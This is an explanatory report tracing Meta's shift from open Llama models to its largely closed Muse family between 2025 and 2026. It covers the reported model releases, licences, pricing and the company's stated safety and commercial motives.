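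Behemoth's poor performance is the best-documented explanation for abandoning it. The Times reported poor internal results, and the Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's engineers and researchers feared the model would fall short of the company's public claims. On July 11, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a technical post-mortem, *Meta Superintelligence* (Dylan Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), which Analytics India Magazine summarized.

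SemiAnalysis blamed part of Behemoth's trouble on chunked attention. A language model normally relates each piece of text to everything before it. Under chunked attention, the model divides the text into fixed blocks and relates each piece only to earlier text in the same block, which saves memory. Behemoth lost the connection when an argument ran from one block into the next, so it struggled with long chains of reasoning. Partway through training, Meta also changed how the model assigned text to its specialized "experts" and where its web data came from. SemiAnalysis added that Meta had adopted some design choices without properly testing their individual effects. SemiAnalysis is an outside firm and presented part of its diagnosis as a belief, but its overall verdict agrees with the newspapers' reporting.

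None of this explains why a replacement should be closed, since a better model would, if anything, have strengthened the case for openness. CNBC's report, which Siegler quotes at length in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, suggests a possible link. Some of Meta's staff had wanted Llama 4 to keep the older "dense" design, in which a model uses all its parameters on every piece of text. Meta had planned to build improved voice recognition on that design, and outside developers generally find dense models easier to adapt. Meta instead chose the mixture-of-experts design, partly because DeepSeek had succeeded with it, and disappointed developers who wanted an improved Llama 3. Zuckerberg had expected Meta to benefit from openness through outsiders' improvements. If fewer of them wanted to build on Llama, Meta had less to gain from releasing it openly.

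Zuckerberg himself raised the fear of helping competitors on the earnings call, but commentators often exaggerated the main example, DeepSeek. Quartz wrote that DeepSeek had built superior models on Llama's foundation, and Siegler wrote that its R1 model was "largely distilled from Llama". The Next Web (2026) describes a more limited connection, in which R1 came with smaller distilled models built on Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek made those by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs, so they are not evidence that R1 itself came from Llama.

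In December 2025, CNBC reported frustration inside Meta that competitors, including Chinese labs, had used Llama's architecture to build their own systems, according to eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source*. DIGITIMES's summary of the same reporting named DeepSeek specifically. The belief was exaggerated, but it could still have influenced Meta's decisions. CNBC's report supports that motive, although it came five months after the July discussions.

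The need for revenue was mostly an inference in July 2025, though a reasonable one. On the day of the Times report, Zuckerberg said Meta would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in computing power for superintelligence. Siegler also wrote that Meta had asked other companies to help pay for Llama, and that none agreed because they could get the model for free.

Meta's statements to investors give little support to the idea that it was about to start selling access to a model. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said on the call that she did not expect generative AI to contribute meaningfully to revenue in 2025 or 2026. Zuckerberg listed five business opportunities: advertising, more engaging content, business messaging, the Meta AI assistant and devices. A closed model could have helped with these even if Meta did not sell access to it, by giving Meta's products abilities that competitors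 could not copy. Zuckerberg had foreseen this in 2024, when he said that releasing a model would become trickier if it was more of the product itself.

Stronger evidence that Meta planned to charge for a model came in December, when Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was shifting the company's focus to a model that customers would pay to use. Bloomberg's sources described plans at the end of the year, so their accounts do not establish what Wang's group intended in July.

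In his letter, Zuckerberg gave safety as his only reason for caution about open source. ITdaily's *Is Meta Reversing its Stance on Open-Source AI?* called it "striking" that Meta would now use security as an argument against openness, after Zuckerberg had promoted open models for years. The published summaries of the July discussions mention poor performance and doubts about strategy, but no finding that Behemoth was dangerous.

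Zuckerberg wrote in the letter that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", which Tom's Guide described as AI refining its own abilities without human input. On the earnings call he gave a more modest example, saying that teams at Meta had adapted Llama 4 to build agents that could help improve Facebook's algorithm, and that this was happening only "in low volume". Meta had already published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April. His safety argument was therefore a forecast about much stronger AI, and he offered no evidence that Meta already had a model too dangerous to release.

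## Which models did Meta open and which did it keep closed afterwards?

Meta released its next flagship model after Llama 4 a year later, in April 2026. The model was closed and belonged to a new family called Muse. Meta then opened two other Muse models, a small one in August and a large one in October. However, outsiders could not download Meta's best released model at any point between April and October.

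| Date in 2026 | Model | How people could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Closed: Meta's own apps, plus a private preview for selected partners |
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed: public preview through a paid interface |
| By August 10 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first; probably the basis of Muse Spark Open |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Open-weight, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
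| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed; Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed: paid interface and Meta's coding tool |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | Open-weight, under a custom licence with commercial limits |

### From Avocado to Muse Spark

In December 2025, the press reported that Meta was building a model code-named Avocado and might keep it closed. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Meta had postponed Avocado's release, planned for that month, and that the model trailed those of Google and others in coding, reasoning and writing. According to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*, the Times also suggested that Meta might temporarily license Google's Gemini for its products. The Times had reported a similar idea in June 2025, of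 using models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Meta launched Avocado on April 8 as Muse Spark. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar push into AI. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that development took nine months, so work began around July 2025, when Wang's group reportedly discussed replacing Behemoth. Avocado was therefore probably the replacement, but the timing does not show that the group had already decided to keep it closed.

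Meta kept Muse Spark's weights, architecture and code private. Zuckerberg said on launch day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Shortly before, Axios' *Scoop* had reported that Meta planned to eventually offer open versions of the new models, after holding back some pieces and checking for new safety risks, but to keep some of the largest proprietary. Axios called this a hybrid strategy and noted that Alibaba had recently closed its most powerful Qwen models too.

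Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compiled by an independent testing company. That put it in the top five, just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In July, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Muse Spark had trailed two Chinese open-weight models of about the same age, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. They considered this arguably a step backward, since the best Llama 3 models had led other open models when they came out. An unnamed Meta executive conceded that Muse Spark had gaps and called it "an early data point on our trajectory".

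If SemiAnalysis is right, developers could download a better model for free, so Meta was not protecting a technical lead by keeping Muse Spark closed. According to a Particle News summary, Wang told Bloomberg that the reason was safety, because tests early in training had indicated elevated risks, including biological ones. This account is second-hand, but it is more specific than Zuckerberg's in July 2025, when he mentioned only "novel safety concerns".

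### Selling access

Meta began charging outside developers for access with Muse Spark 1.1, which it released in public preview on July 9. Developers' software sends requests to the model on Meta's computers through the Meta Model API. Weiss (2026) reported in Fortune that Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Kan and colleagues tried Muse Spark 1.1 before its release and judged it roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 or GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, for general agent work. Meta priced it just below GLM 5.2, which they thought was deliberate. They also found that the Meta model tended to ignore warnings in code instead of fixing them, and they did not plan to move any of their own work to it.

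Zuckerberg said other labs' pricing was "very extreme" and had "very high margins". DeepLearning.AI's article *Meta Sparks A Price War* pointed out that Meta could subsidize its models with advertising revenue, while labs that depend on subscriptions and API fees could not. It also noted that a comparable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, cost less to run. Meta's low prices suggest that it wanted customers more than immediate profit.

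### Muse Glimmer and the August letter

On August 10, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model distilled from the larger, closed Muse Spark. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics card. Meta designed it for agents that run continuously on the owner's machine. It takes images as well as text, as the technical introduction on Hugging Face shows. Meta called it "one of the highest-performing models of its size", which is a narrower claim than being the best open model.

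Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence was more permissive than any Meta had given Llama. It doesn't limit the size of the user's business or restrict how the model may be used, so it meets the strict standard for an open-source licence, which Llama's licences never did.

Glimmer came out about 16 months after Scout and Maverick. Meta still released some model weights in between. FAIR published the vision model DINOv3 in August 2025 and Code World Model, a language model for research on programming, in September. Neither was a general-purpose successor to Llama, so developers who had built products on Llama went without one during that time.

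Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word letter with the release. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that he warned against letting a few people, companies or governments, or "AI itself", control superintelligence. He also complained that most other labs were building AI for institutions, which would shift power away from individuals. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others in the industry were discussing.

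He repeated the argument of his 2024 letter, with more emphasis on China. He opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted the US government to remove obstacles for American ones instead. He argued that even a one-month delay to American releases could help foreign labs get ahead. He also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", though a year earlier he had worried about open releases helping competitors.

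Open weights were only part of his remedy. He also promised free or affordable access to Meta's tools, with an auction to set the price of computing power for paid use. This would spread the benefits of AI but do less to spread control over it, because people who can use a model only through Meta's service still depend on Meta.

The letter made two firmer promises. Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them, a decision the 2025 framework had left to senior managers. Meta would also open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time, so in August Meta appeared to be about to open its flagship.

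### Muse Wonder stays closed

Meta released three stronger models before it kept that promise. The first was Muse Spark 1.3, on September 2. Wang said it outperformed every Chinese model, wrote better code than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could compete with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cautioned that such comparisons are hard to check. Meta had not decided whether to open 1.3 but still planned to open 1.2.

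On October 12, Meta launched Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's best models and a major step toward personal superintelligence. Meta trained them at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data center, and emphasized that they can remember a user's information between conversations and keep working toward a goal after hitting obstacles. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta's benchmarks showed them matching or beating the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

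An outside assessment was nearly as favorable. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed the Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, follows open models closely and has often criticized restrictive licences, so he had no obvious reason to flatter Meta.

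Meta sold developers access to Muse Wonder through the Meta Model API and offered Wonder Full to subscribers of Muse Code, its coding tool. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Meta had not said whether it would publish Wonder's weights. Wang told Fried only that "we're still committed to open source".

Wang was clearer three days later, when he told Bloomberg, "We will generally not open-source our most powerful models," and gave "both safety and capabilities" as the reason (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that he added that it was very important to keep opening good models over time and that Meta intended to do so. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, but Wang was describing a policy for Meta's best models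 as a class, which the company had not stated in July 2025.

Constantin thought Zuckerberg had said nearly the opposite five weeks earlier, when he told the Sources podcast that it was quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Zuckerberg was talking about models that a lab keeps to itself, and Meta lets customers use Muse Wonder. But a company can "release" a model in this sense to paying customers without letting anyone download it.

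### What Meta published as Muse Spark Open

Wang made his remark on October 15, the day Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and uses 42 billion of them at a time. It can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Meta built it mainly for coding and long tasks that an agent carries out in many steps.

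In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company reports that the model runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the arithmetic works:

816 billion parameters × 1 byte = 816 gigabytes

2 × 512 gigabytes = 1,024 gigabytes

At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights alone would take 1,632 gigabytes and would not fit. Users need a compressed version and two expensive computers, which a small company could afford but most households could not. This weakens one of Zuckerberg's arguments from July 2025, that some models were becoming too big for most other people to use. Meta had now opened a very large model and worked with Apple to make it practical.

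Lambert called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model "by quite some margin". He ranked it above GLM 5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from the summer. By his count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American startup Reflection.

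Meta gave the model additional safety training before releasing it. A closed model usually runs behind other safeguards, such as filters that check requests and answers, but a downloaded copy may run without any. According to Meta's documentation, which Lambert quotes, the training made the model more robust against misuse "without system guardrails", but Meta still advised developers to add their own. Meta also said that the model met the release thresholds in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and that a full evaluation report would follow. It did not say in the announcement how well the training would hold up if someone fine-tuned the model to remove it.

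**The licence.** Muse Spark Open comes with the Muse Model License, which is much stricter than Glimmer's. Lambert lists four main conditions:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence from Meta.
- Users must accept a policy on acceptable uses.
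- The terms extend to modified versions of the model and to its outputs.

Companies may use the model for internal research and applications. Its threshold of $20 million a month affects many more companies than the limit in Llama 4's licence, which excluded businesses with 700 million monthly users and so affected only a few very large companies. Lambert explained that other developers of open models use similar thresholds to get a share of the revenue when cloud companies resell access. Zuckerberg had wanted such a share from Microsoft and Amazon in 2024.

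The condition on outputs fits poorly with the August letter, in which Zuckerberg defended the right to learn from anything one can observe. Lambert found it legally unclear whether developers could safely train other models on Muse Spark Open's outputs. He expected many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but he still thought such complicated terms were an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

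Lambert inferred that Muse Spark Open was much more likely a safety-tuned version of Muse Spark 1.2 than of 1.3. Some observers suspected that it was 1.3 damaged by safety training, because it came out after 1.3 but scored lower. However, its score on the Artificial Analysis index is only one point from 1.2's, and Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to open 1.2. The name of an image file on Meta's announcement page, which includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights", also suggests that the model is based on 1.2.

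If Lambert is right, Meta kept its August promise after a little more than nine weeks. By then 1.2 was no longer the flagship, because Meta had surpassed it with 1.3 and again with Wonder. Meta therefore opened an older model, although the promise had sounded like a plan to open its best one.

### How the claims of July 2025 turned out

Later events can show whether Meta did what the group reportedly discussed, and whether it did what its spokespeople promised. They cannot prove or disprove the New York Times article, because it reported a discussion rather than a decision.

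| Claim in mid-2025 | What had happened by October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Leaders discussed abandoning Behemoth | Meta apparently never released it; no launch followed the preview of April 2025 |
| They discussed a closed model in its place | Muse Spark became the flagship in April 2026, and later flagships were closed too |
| Meta was "fully committed to developing Llama", with several more releases in 2025 | Llama 4 was the last Llama family, and Muse replaced it |
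| Meta would continue "releasing leading open source models" | Partly true: after a 16-month gap, Meta led among American open models but not worldwide |
| Meta would train "a mix of open and closed models" | True |

Meta fell furthest short of its promise about Llama. VentureBeat wrote that the series had come to a "screeching halt" after Llama 4, and Ars Technica called Muse Spark a clean break from it. The promise of "leading" open models is harder to judge because the spokesperson did not say whom Meta would lead. Muse Spark Open was not among the best open models when Meta released it, as Llama 3.1 405B had been. If the promise meant continuous releases, Meta had broken it before August 2026.

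### What the releases suggest about motive

The evidence that Meta keeps models closed to make money is much stronger now than it was in July 2025. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, offers Wonder Full through a subscription and planned to bring Wonder to its Muse assistant for paying subscribers first. Even under the licence for Muse Spark Open, Meta can charge larger companies. If Meta released Wonder's weights for free, cloud companies could sell the same model at any price.

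The evidence on safety is more mixed. Meta did extra work before opening Muse Spark Open and, on Lambert's account, accepted a slightly lower score for it, which is some evidence that its concern was sincere. If the first Muse Spark really did raise biological risks, the later release suggests that Meta thought training could reduce them enough. Safety would then explain a delay better than a permanent policy. Wang's remark is ambiguous, because "capabilities" could mean dangerous abilities or valuable ones. Axios leaned toward the second reading in April, when it described Meta as closed where Meta believed its biggest models gave it a competitive edge.

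Nolan suggested that Meta still published models because it was trying to regain momentum after several weaker ones, and because openness gave it a political argument for government support. Wang made a version of that argument in October, saying that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. Publishing could also help Meta commercially. Lambert has found that developers adopt Western open models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so Meta could win many users without having the best open model.

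Constantin pointed to European law as another possible incentive. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful models. This could help explain why Meta opened Glimmer, which is small and has a permissive licence. It explains Muse Spark Open less well, because that model might be large enough to fall into the systemic-risk category, and its commercial restrictions make it doubtful that it counts as free and open.
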